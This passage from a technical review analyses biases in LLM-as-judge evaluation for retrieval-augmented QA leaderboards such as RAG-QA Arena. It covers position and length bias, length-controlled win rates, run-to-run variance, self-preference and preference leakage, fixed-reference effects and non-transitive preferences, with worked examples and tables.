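| Global, diversity | GPT-5.4 | 59% | 56% | 57% |

In the first row, at least 85% of the verdicts changed with the order of the summaries, since GraphRAG can have won in both positions on at most 12% of the questions and lost in both on at most 3%. The average of 54% is close to even mainly because those changed verdicts split equally between the two systems. That average is poor evidence that the summaries were equally comprehensive, and GPT-5.4 ranked GraphRAG well behind.

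GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to answer order than GPT-4o overall, though not on every comparison. Han, Shomer and colleagues recommend averaging over both orders and, where possible, using several judges. Using several judges matters because they can disagree even after averaging. On diversity, GPT-4o clearly favored local GraphRAG, while GPT-5.4 rated the two systems even.

### One random order or both orders

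RAG-QA Arena judges each pair of answers once, in a random order. The random order stops any system from gaining by always coming first, but position bias still affects the scores.

Suppose a system's answer is better than the reference on 40% of questions, but on a random 30% of questions the judge ignores quality and picks whichever answer comes first. If the system always came first, it would score 0.7 × 40% + 30% = 58%, and if it always came second, it would score 28%. With a random order, it would come first about half the time and score 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 50% = 43% on average.

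The score is still 3 points too high, because the verdict on 30% of the questions is effectively a coin flip, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. A second system with a true win rate of 36% would score 40.2%, shrinking the gap between the systems from 4 points to 2.8. As with other judging errors, the ranking can reverse if the bias affects one system more. If the judge relied on position for 60% of the second system's questions, that system would score 44.4% and rank above the first.

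Judging both orders replaces each coin flip with one win and one loss, which together count as half a win. The average score is still 43%, so the bias towards 50% remains, but the coin flips no longer add random variation. On 1,610 questions, a tenth of the full set, the margin of error falls from ±2.4 points to ±2.0.

If more questions are available, judging twice as many once each would reduce the noise further, to a margin of ±1.7, with the same number of verdicts. Judging both orders is more useful for showing which verdicts depend on position. In this example, the same answer wins in both orders on 70% of the questions, and the system wins 40% of those, which is its true win rate. Real data won't match this closely, because order probably matters most when two answers are close in quality. But publishing each system's share of inconsistent verdicts would still warn readers when the judge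 was often choosing by position.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues used AlpacaEval's questions to compare judging answers in both orders with judging them in one random order. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, using both orders reduced inconsistent preferences among three models by 17% to 44%. Doing so didn't help with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose preferences depended so heavily on position that most of them averaged out to near-ties.

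They also tried changing the prompt. When GPT-4 Turbo compared two models of similar quality, its preference stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped for 59% of the questions. Asking it to reason before choosing raised this to 71%, but also allowing ties brought it back down to 59%. RAG-QA Arena's prompt asks for brief reasoning and allows ties, so the reasoning may have done little to make its verdicts more consistent.

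Zarei and colleagues found that adding a tie option, which spares a judge from guessing when it can't separate two answers, made verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings. Often the judge declared a tie with the answers in one order and picked a winner when they were swapped. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet its inconsistency when the article came first rose from 53% to 70%, so just mentioning ties changed its choices.

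A tie option worked much better when the judge first wrote an analysis of each summary and then compared them on one criterion at a time. Together, the two changes reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%. However, the judges picked the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and more than half were ties both times, so it would take many more questions to separate two systems with such a judge.

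### Length bias

Zeng and colleagues again compared two runs of LightRAG to measure length bias, this time correcting for position bias. The answers averaged about 200 tokens. When one answer was 25 tokens longer than the other, its win rate was more than 50 percentage points higher, which means it won at least three times as often if there were no ties.

Not every judge favours longer answers. Soumik expanded 50 answers to nearly three times their length, without intending to improve them, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one. The difference was 44 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was −4 for GPT-4o and −12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, these last two results are hard to distinguish from no bias.

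Soumik also cut 25 answers short, so that the longer version of each was more complete. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which did not reward padding.

Length is hard to separate from completeness outside such controlled tests. RAG-QA Arena instructs its judge to prefer the answer with more true or helpful information, which takes more words to convey. If longer answers win more often, the judge may be following its instructions. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research that concluded longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

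The same doubt applies to the 25-token result. An extra 25 tokens is enough for another fact, and one of the judge's criteria was comprehensiveness. Zeng and colleagues say that the core contents were similar, and that adding meaningless tokens can also improve an answer's chances. The effect of meaningless tokens is better evidence of bias, but they give no figure for it. The padded LFRQA answers in ContextualJudgeBench are more directly relevant to RAG-QA Arena. GPT-4o and o1 must often have preferred them to the concise originals.

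### Length-controlled win rates

One remedy is to estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. Dubois and colleagues do this for AlpacaEval with a regression that predicts the judge's preference on each question. In simplified notation, it is

P(system wins) = logistic(q + b × tanh(d / s) + c),

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Here q is the overall difference in quality between the system and the reference, and c adjusts for how difficult the particular question is. The middle term is the effect of length. It depends on d, the system's answer length minus the reference's, divided by s, the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off, so that the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. The regression estimates b separately for each system.

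The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predictions over all questions with d set to zero. Suppose q + c is −0.4, b is 0.6, and the system's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference. The length term is then 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, which raises the predicted chance of winning from 40% to 51%.

The correction makes AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate by changing answer length. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when the prompt asked for brevity to 64.3% when it asked for detail. With it, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

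The regression doesn't show why longer answers win, though. If a system writes more when its retriever finds more useful passages, its longer answers will also be better, and the length term will include some of the effect of good retrieval. On RAG-QA Arena, adjusting for length could then penalise a system for completeness, which the benchmark is supposed to reward.

Refusals could cause the opposite problem. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because it attributed the losses to short length. They then limited how much the length term could explain, which reduced the figure to 12.2%. A refusal in RAG-QA Arena is also a very short answer that nearly always loses, so the regression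 might wrongly attribute some of a system's losses from refusals to length. It would be safer to count refusals separately and fit the regression to the remaining answers.

Text crafted to exploit a judge can win without answering the question at all, and no correction for length alone will prevent that.

Asking every system for answers of the same length, as Contextual AI did with 60 words, is simpler and avoids the regression. But some questions need longer answers, and systems don't always follow the instruction. Zarei and colleagues used summaries from four models, and between 7% and 60% of each model's first drafts were within 10% of the target length. A program then counted the words and sent drafts back for revision until they fitted. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a winner before these revisions and 57% after them.

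### Asking the same question twice

A judge can also change its verdict when nothing in the prompt has changed. One cause is the randomness that the temperature setting controls. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of repeated verdicts that changed from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remaining changes to small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process requests.

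Judges that reason at length before answering may give less repeatable verdicts. In Zarei and colleagues' tests, repeating an identical request changed 11% to 15% of verdicts from the two reasoning judges, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, compared with 2% to 4% from the other two judges. One reason is that users cannot lower GPT-5-mini's temperature.

The effect of random variation depends on the number of questions. If a tenth of the verdicts change between wins and losses from one run to the next, random variation in a single run adds about ±3.6 points of uncertainty to a win rate on 150 questions, but only ±0.3 on 16,100. This fits the results of Zeng and colleagues, who compared FastGraphRAG, another graph-based system, with plain retrieval five times on the same questions. FastGraphRAG won twice, plain retrieval won twice, and they tied once.

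Rerunning the judge is a low priority for a leaderboard as large as RAG-QA Arena. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that between a fifth and three-quarters of neighbouring pairs of systems on a leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because the set of questions was limited. Random variation in a single run made at most one more pair indistinguishable. Of 15 pairs of systems, 12 kept the expected order in every rerun of the main judge, but only 8 kept it with every judge. Trying a second judge is therefore probably a better use of the money than rerunning the first.

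### The corrected results for graph-based systems

Zeng and colleagues combined three corrections and applied them to LightRAG, FastGraphRAG, Microsoft's GraphRAG and plain retrieval. GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged all the answers.

Both systems first answer freely. The system with the shorter answer then answers again, aiming for the length of the longer one. If the lengths still differ by more than 10 words after several attempts, a language model adds words to the shorter answer without changing its meaning. This works for 85% of answer pairs, and the rest are discarded. The judge then scores both answers from 0 to 5 on several criteria, twice in each order, and the answer with the higher average wins. The whole evaluation is repeated 25 times, and the spread of win rates is reported. Each question therefore needs 100 judgments per pair of systems.

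Under the old method, LightRAG beat plain retrieval by 72% to 28%. After the corrections, plain retrieval was slightly ahead. The table shows the overall order on three collections of textbooks and what each system used per question.

| Place | System | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FastGraphRAG | 16,529 | 8.8 |
| 2 | Microsoft GraphRAG | 326,200 | 25.8 |
| 3 | Plain retrieval | 4,213 | 11.6 |
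| 4 | LightRAG | 19,650 | 18.3 |

In direct comparisons, FastGraphRAG's win rate was 21 points higher than LightRAG's, and Microsoft GraphRAG's was 11 points higher than LightRAG's. The gap was under 8 points in every other pairing, so Microsoft GraphRAG had at most a small lead over plain retrieval despite using 77 times as many tokens.

Even the order of systems with similar scores is uncertain. With 450 questions, 150 per collection, the margin of error for the gap between two systems can be as large as ±8 points if a fifth of the comparisons are ties. Repeating the evaluation 25 times reduces the effect of random variation in the judge's verdicts, but not the error from the small sample of questions.

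The change from earlier results also looks bigger than it is. On the agriculture collection, LightRAG's developers reported a win rate of 66.7% against plain retrieval, while Zeng and colleagues found 39.1%. But the old method didn't allow ties, and with the new one, more than 20% of verdicts are ties in most comparisons. If 20% were ties and each counted as half a win, LightRAG's win rate would be about 49%, so it no longer leads but isn't clearly worse than plain retrieval. The questions also changed, because Zeng and colleagues thought many of the old ones were too vague to test retrieval.

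The length correction is the most questionable step. A system made to write a longer answer will probably use more of its retrieved passages, so its second answer may contain facts that the first left out. The judge then compares LightRAG with a version of plain retrieval that no user would have seen. If LightRAG's longer answers were better partly because they covered more, the correction removes a real advantage along with the bias. There is some sign of this on the music collection, where LightRAG still did better than plain retrieval on comprehensiveness after the correction. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own method, which controls a summary's length but doesn't guarantee that its content stays the same.

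Discarding 15% of the pairs could also distort the results, since they may come from the questions on which the systems differ most, for instance because one system gives a very short answer. A good check would be to keep these pairs, shorten the longer answer in each, and see whether the ranking stays the same.

Zeng and colleagues also replaced "diversity" with "relevance" as a criterion. That probably hurt some graph-based systems, because global GraphRAG did well on diversity in Han, Shomer and colleagues' tests. With so many changes at once, we can't tell how much of LightRAG's lost lead was due to position, length or the new criteria. The comparison of LightRAG with itself doesn't have this problem, and it shows on its own that a 72% to 28% win under the old method was weak evidence of a better system.

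## Whether a judge favours its own model's answers

In the corrected comparison of graph-based systems, GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged every answer, so any bias towards its own answers would have helped all four systems about equally. In RAG-QA Arena, however, the judge, GPT-4-0125-preview, is also one of the ranked models. It came sixth, and the related models GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo are at or near the top. If the judge favours its own answers or those of related models, some of these rankings may be too high.

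### Separating bias from quality

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so self-preference is only the part of the preference that quality doesn't justify. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this with the Bradley-Terry formula. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and a rival's, and b the judge's bias towards its own. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the same logistic function as in the length correction. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The paper's DBG score is the average difference between these two probabilities. If δ and b are both 0.4, an unbiased judge picks the answer 60% of the time and the biased one 69%, so the score is 9 percentage points.

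Nobody can observe δ directly, so the majority verdict of three unrelated models served as the unbiased "gold" judgment. It matched human choices on 74 of 100 questions. Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's on 52.3% of questions, while the gold judges preferred Qwen's on 54.5%. If anything, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, although the 52.3% alone would suggest slight self-preference.

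Questions with a checkable answer allow a cleaner test of self-preference. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on maths, factual and coding questions, then looked at the pairs in which only one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own maths answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time.

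Both figures can be true because the model is seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 95 of 100 such pairs. If it picks its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, it is right in 95 of the 99 cases where it picks itself, or about 96%. Most of a strong judge's preference for its own answers can therefore be legitimate, even if it usually picks them when they are wrong.

### Guessing that looks like self-preference

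In tests by Chen, Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7%, compared with 2.1% for the 14B version. They conclude that larger models are less biased. But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If the gold judges give those answers 8%, the DBG score is the difference, 42%, even though the judge has no self-preference.

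Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by rerunning four earlier studies, including the two above. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse one, then replaced it with a similarly inferior answer from another model. They counted as self-preference only the amount by which the judge favoured its own answer more than the replacement. The table shows some of their results on AlpacaEval's questions.

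| Judge | Preference for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest judge was guessing. Across all experiments, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

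That is a strong correction to the earlier research, but it is less reassuring for leaderboards than the average suggests. Leaderboards normally use a large judge, and among these Qwen models the remaining excess grows with size, the reverse of the original conclusion.

### What newer judges do

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found self-preference in all eight of the recent models tested. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the average rank the other seven models gave the same answers.

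The table shows four of the judges. The ranks are worked out from the published averages, and 1 is best.

| Judge | Share of rivals it ranked below its own answer | Rank of its answers by other judges | Rank by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 7.0 | 6.7 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above nearly every rival, but the other judges also ranked it near the top. It already averaged first place in its own ranking, so its measured bias could hardly have been higher. The smaller gap between its ranking of itself and the other judges' ranking therefore doesn't show that it is fairer than Sol. Random guessing can't explain Sol's result, because a judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average.

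Comparing judges' verdicts on the same answer removes the effect of that answer's quality, but it doesn't show which judge is right. Sol could be correct about its own answers and the other seven judges wrong. A physician review that might have settled this was still incomplete.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found bias in both directions. The judges compared pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. The paper measured how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge picked a given answer when neither was its own. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer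 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

These results need not conflict with the medical ones, since the two studies tested different models on different questions. "Equal quality" here also means only that two particular models judged the answers equal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's different judgements may have been justified. But judges differ so much that it would be unwise to assume any particular one has the average amount of bias.

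### Recognition, familiarity and style

One proposed cause of this bias is that a model recognises its own text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found that models better at recognising their own writing also favour it more. Another proposed cause is that judges may prefer predictable text, whoever wrote it. A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text is unusually predictable to it.

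*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested both explanations, familiarity and recognition, using a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours its own outputs. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on coding problems but only 1.03 on health questions, so familiarity doesn't fully explain the bias on coding problems. On those problems, the ratio rose to 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. This fits the recognition explanation, but a judge might also be more likely to identify an answer as its own if it rates that answer highly.

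Chae and colleagues tested for self-preference without having judges score their own writing. Ten models each chose 20 ready-made story ingredients, such as a setting or an event, from a list of 200, and then scored one another's selections. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

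They then added labels, some of them false. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and those labelled as another language model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had really made them. Authorship labels can bias a judge even when there is no style to recognise. RAG-QA Arena avoids this by calling the answers 1 and 2.

Hiding the names doesn't remove the bias, however. On the doctors' questions, the bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and slightly smaller, 1.15 places, with names shown. Perhaps some judges didn't connect a model's name with themselves, or adjusted their rankings to offset the bias.

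The remaining possible explanation is style. Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, and the DBG score of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. They report that the rewriting barely affected the content. But if the rewriting made the two answers more equal in quality, the score of a judge that was partly guessing would also fall.

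### Models trained on the judge's output

A judge can also favour answers from other models that were trained on its output. Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one, and the trained model may pick up traits that the stronger model scores highly when it acts as a judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, the students, on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other. For a pair of judges, the leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o's student has a win rate of 60% with GPT-4o as judge and 40% with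 Gemini, the average is 50%, and the 10-point difference is an excess of 20%.

The next table shows the scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, as the judge becomes less closely related to the model that wrote their training data.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
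| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect varies by pair and was almost absent between students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with average scores of −0.1% and 1.7%. A judge doesn't seem to need to recognise its student's answers to favour them. The judges identified their students' answers no better than chance, although a small classifier told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. Removing stylistic habits from the answers cut the score for one pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, so the judges were probably responding to a style they couldn't identify.

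Judges can also favour models from their own family when the task includes human-written references. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write and score captions for 4,500 images. All 12 favoured their own captions, with or without human captions to consult, and some related models favoured one another. The researchers suggest that reused components and overlapping training data may explain this. Their method standardises the scores, so it is clearer which models a judge favours than how strongly.

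For a leaderboard, this means that choosing a judge that isn't a competitor may not be enough to avoid this bias. A competitor may have been trained on the judge's output, and most developers don't disclose their training data.

### The effect under a fixed reference

With LFRQA as the reference, the judge compares every system's answers with human answers. A judge that favours machine-written text in general will therefore raise every system's score, while one that favours its own model family will raise only the scores of systems that use models from that family.

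Suppose system A truly beats the reference on 40% of questions and system B on 36%, ignoring ties. The judge's general preference for machine text adds 0.3 to each system's log-odds of winning. If B belongs to the judge's model family, its log-odds rise by another 0.2.

| System | True win rate | Judge favours machine text | Judge also favours B's family |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.0% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
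| B | 36.0% | 43.2% | 48.1% |

The general preference makes both systems look closer to human quality than they are, but A stays ahead. The family preference puts B first.

If the judge's own model wrote the reference, as in AlpacaEval, the same family preference lowers the scores of systems from other families. Suppose the true win rates against that reference were also 40% and 36%. A would drop to 35.3%, while B would stay at 36% because the judge would favour B and the reference equally, so B would again rank above A. Using a human reference changes which system's score shifts, but it doesn't cancel B's advantage.

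### Testing RAG-QA Arena's judge

Han and colleagues published human and judge verdicts for three systems on the same 700 questions, which allows a rough test. The judge declares fewer ties than people do, so the fairest comparison is each system's share of wins minus its share of losses, which counts a tie as zero.

| System | Wins minus losses, people | Wins minus losses, judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
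| GPT-4-0125-preview (the judge's own model) | −29.2 | −31.1 | −1.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −22.7 | −22.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | −41.0 | −46.6 | −5.6 |

The judge was slightly harder on its own answers than people were, so it did not favour them here. It also did not favour machine-written text over the human reference, since none of the three systems did better with the judge than with people.

All three changes could be due to sampling error, though. Given how closely the human and judge verdicts correlate, each change has a standard error of about 3.3 points, or a 95% margin of about ±6.5 points.

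If the judge favoured its own model's answers, GPT-4 would have a better result than the other two systems. Their average change was −2.9 points, and GPT-4 did about 1 point better, with a margin of roughly ±8 if the errors are independent. The data are therefore compatible with a bias of up to 9 points in wins minus losses. This is about 4.5 points of win rate, because turning a loss into a win changes wins minus losses by two. In the full ranking, GPT-4-0125-preview is only 1.4 points ahead of Mixtral 8x7B in seventh place.

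The three systems also can't show whether the judge favours models from its own family, because the only OpenAI model among them is the judge itself. There are no human verdicts on GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o leads Mixtral 8x22B by 2.4 points, so a fairly small family preference could account for its first place. Detecting a preference of that size would take human verdicts on about 2,600 questions for each of the two systems, nearly four times the original sample. A cheaper first step would be to have a judge model from another company compare each system's answers with LFRQA's and see whether the lead shrinks.

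### Evidence from retrieval tasks

The bias might matter less when an answer has to come from documents, since facts should count for more than style. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue something like this in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B rewrite 2,000 human-written passages that each answered a question. The two models then rated the passages from 1 to 5, first for general quality and then for how well they suited the question.

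The table shows how much higher each model rated the rewritten passages than the human ones.

| Questions and rater | Quality: GPT's text | Quality: Llama's text | Suitability: GPT's text | Suitability: Llama's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, GPT | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| MS MARCO, GPT | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| MS MARCO, Llama | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

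Asking about suitability made the differences too small to be statistically significant for GPT, but more than doubled them for Llama on Natural Questions, which the paper's title doesn't reflect. Even the bias under the quality prompt isn't clearly self-preference, since GPT rated Llama's text above its own. Most of it looks like a preference for machine-written text, which would help every system against LFRQA.

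In a second experiment, the models answered questions using two passages. When both passages were correct, neither model consistently relied on the one it had written. When GPT had a true passage written by a human and a false one it had written itself, it followed the true one about 70% of the time. Accuracy mattered more than authorship, but GPT's error rate was still high.

However, when GPT wrote a new passage to answer the question instead of rewriting a human one, it preferred its own passage 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. Each figure comes from only 100 passages, and GPT's passages may really have been more useful. But answers in RAG-QA Arena are also written for a specific question, so this exception may be the closest match to what its judge evaluates.

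More fundamentally, the study tests how models select and use passages, not how they judge finished answers. Its encouraging result mostly concerns the RAG system, while a leaderboard's judge has the role that the title calls a "biased evaluator".

Later evidence from factual tasks is mixed. Li, Sun and colleagues found the least preference leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as maths, and more on writing and programming. They also found less when judges cited objective criteria such as completeness than when they cited fairness. This is mildly reassuring for RAG-QA Arena, which stresses truth and completeness. But all eight judges favoured themselves on the clinical questions, which were also about facts, though the study doesn't describe giving the judges any retrieved passages.

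### Reducing the bias

More detailed grading criteria may not reduce self-preference much. When Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria and asked only for an overall ranking, self-preference barely changed, from 1.22 places to 1.26.

Yang and colleagues had more success by having judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then picking the answer that won on most of these criteria. This reduced the bias of the most affected models by 31.5% on average. The method would need changing to fit RAG-QA Arena's rules, which put truth first, because a false answer could lose on accuracy and still win overall on depth, logic and clarity.

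Another option is to ask the judge to reason at length before giving its verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this made judges less likely to defend their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of a benefit after correcting for guessing.

Li, Sun and colleagues tested several remedies for preference leakage on human-labelled comparisons involving students of GPT-4. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured a student than wrongly rejected one. The gap was 17.8 points without any remedy, 18.3 with an extra instruction in the prompt, 18.7 after paraphrasing the answers and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. RAG-QA Arena's human verdicts could be used for this adjustment, but they cover only three systems, and a correction that treats model families differently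 would need examples from each family.

A leaderboard's operators can also choose a judge with no known connection to the leading competitors, or combine judges from several companies. This choice matters for RAG-QA Arena now that its original judge is no longer available. The fact that the old judge didn't favour its own answers is little evidence about a successor, and the two GPT-5.6 models had the largest self-preference of the eight judges in the medical study. If the replacement comes from OpenAI, someone should repeat the test on the 700 questions with the new judge's own answers and fresh human verdicts.

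## How the choice of fixed reference changes the ranking

Even an unbiased judge can put two systems in the wrong order if it never compares them directly. Suppose systems A and B answer the same 100 questions, and the judge compares each answer with the fixed reference.

| Result against the reference | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both systems lose | 50 |
| Both systems win | 30 |
| Only A wins | 12 |
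| Only B wins | 8 |

A's win rate is 42% and B's is 38%, so the leaderboard puts A first. But this difference comes entirely from the 20 questions out of 100 on which the two systems got different verdicts. The other 80 questions add the same amount to both scores, even if one system's answers were much better.

Suppose the judge compares A and B directly. It picks A on the 12 questions where only A beat the reference, and B on the 8 where only B did. If it also picks B on 48 of the other 80 questions, B wins 56 to 44.

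Comparison with a fixed reference could easily hide a difference between two retrieval-augmented systems. When the retriever finds little, system A might refuse to answer while system B gives a partial answer. Both lose if the reference is a complete human answer, although most people would find B's answer more useful.

The judge in this example could have a consistent order for the three answers on every question. The leaderboard's method needs such transitive preferences, but they aren't enough to make its ranking reliable. Adding questions wouldn't help either, because A would still lead by 4 points on 10,000 questions with the same proportions.

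The NodeRAG results for lifestyle questions show a similar reversal. GraphRAG scored higher than HyDE against LFRQA but lost to HyDE when the two were compared directly. If there were 175 questions, GraphRAG lost to LFRQA on 24 and HyDE lost to it on 30, so the two systems' results against LFRQA could have differed on at most 54 questions.

### Circular preferences

A judge can also be inconsistent. Suppose answer A is the longest of three but contains a small mistake. B is short and correct, and states the fact that A gets wrong. C is correct and longer than B, but doesn't mention that fact. The judge detects the mistake when it compares A with B, so it picks B. It misses the mistake when it compares A with C, and picks A for its extra information. It picks C over B for the same reason. If C is the fixed reference, A wins and B loses, so A ranks above B even though the judge picks B when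 it compares the two directly.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. A preference between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as a tie. The researchers counted the instructions on which the three results didn't fit a single ranking, including cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and milder ones, such as A beating B and B beating C while A and C tie.

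They chose the three models to have either large or small gaps in ability:

| Gap from first to second, and second to third | Models | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large, small | GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small, large | Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 22.9% |
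| Small, small | Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, early GPT-4 | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo was least consistent when all three models were closely matched, which is when a good judge matters most for a leaderboard. GPT-3.5 Turbo was about equally inconsistent however close the models were, probably because answer order determined most of its verdicts.

Most of these violations involve a near-tie. When the researchers stopped treating close preferences as ties, violation rates fell to between 0.2% and 2.9% for both judges. Some of the near-tie violations aren't unreasonable. If A is barely better than B, and B barely better than C, a sensible judge might call both pairs ties and still prefer A to C.

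Position bias also accounts for most of GPT-4 Turbo's violations of transitivity. With the three closely matched models, its preferences in all three pairs stayed the same on 217 instructions when the order of the answers changed, and only one of these instructions produced non-transitive preferences. Order affected at least one preference on the other 588 instructions, and 67 of those produced non-transitive preferences. Xu, Ruis and colleagues argue that the judge's own reasoning is a second cause. One case in 217 is weak evidence for that, although other prompts produced up to ten cases in 181.

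Preferences can also fail to fit a single scale without forming a cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B equal the log-odds that A beats C minus the log-odds that B beats C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues call departures from this prediction soft non-transitivity. In their data, GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The departure is much larger in the opening example, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the win rates of 42% and 38% that A will win 54% of its comparisons with B, but A wins only 44%.

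### The effect of allowing ties

Xu, Ruis and colleagues report that letting the judge declare a tie makes its preferences less transitive, but the detailed results are more mixed. The table shows how many of the 805 instructions led to non-transitive preferences among the three closely matched models.

| Prompt for GPT-4 Turbo | Close preferences counted as ties | Close preferences not counted as ties |
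|---|---|---|
| Choose one answer | 68 | 23 |
| Reason first, then choose | 153 | 47 |
| Reason first, ties allowed | 144 | 92 |

Allowing ties slightly reduced violations by the first count but almost doubled them by the second. When the prompt also included a checklist of criteria, allowing ties increased violations by both counts. RAG-QA Arena's prompt most resembles this combination, shown in the last row, which produced more than twice as many violations by either count as simply choosing an answer.

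*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that a tie option made preferences less transitive. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 68% of answers to AlpacaEval's questions were in non-transitive groups, but by a much stricter measure. The study compared seven models' answers to each question, treated any verdict that changed with the order of the answers as a tie, and counted every answer that belonged to a circle, including circles that contained ties. If A beats B but both tie with C, all three answers count. With seven answers, a few ties can put most of them in circles.

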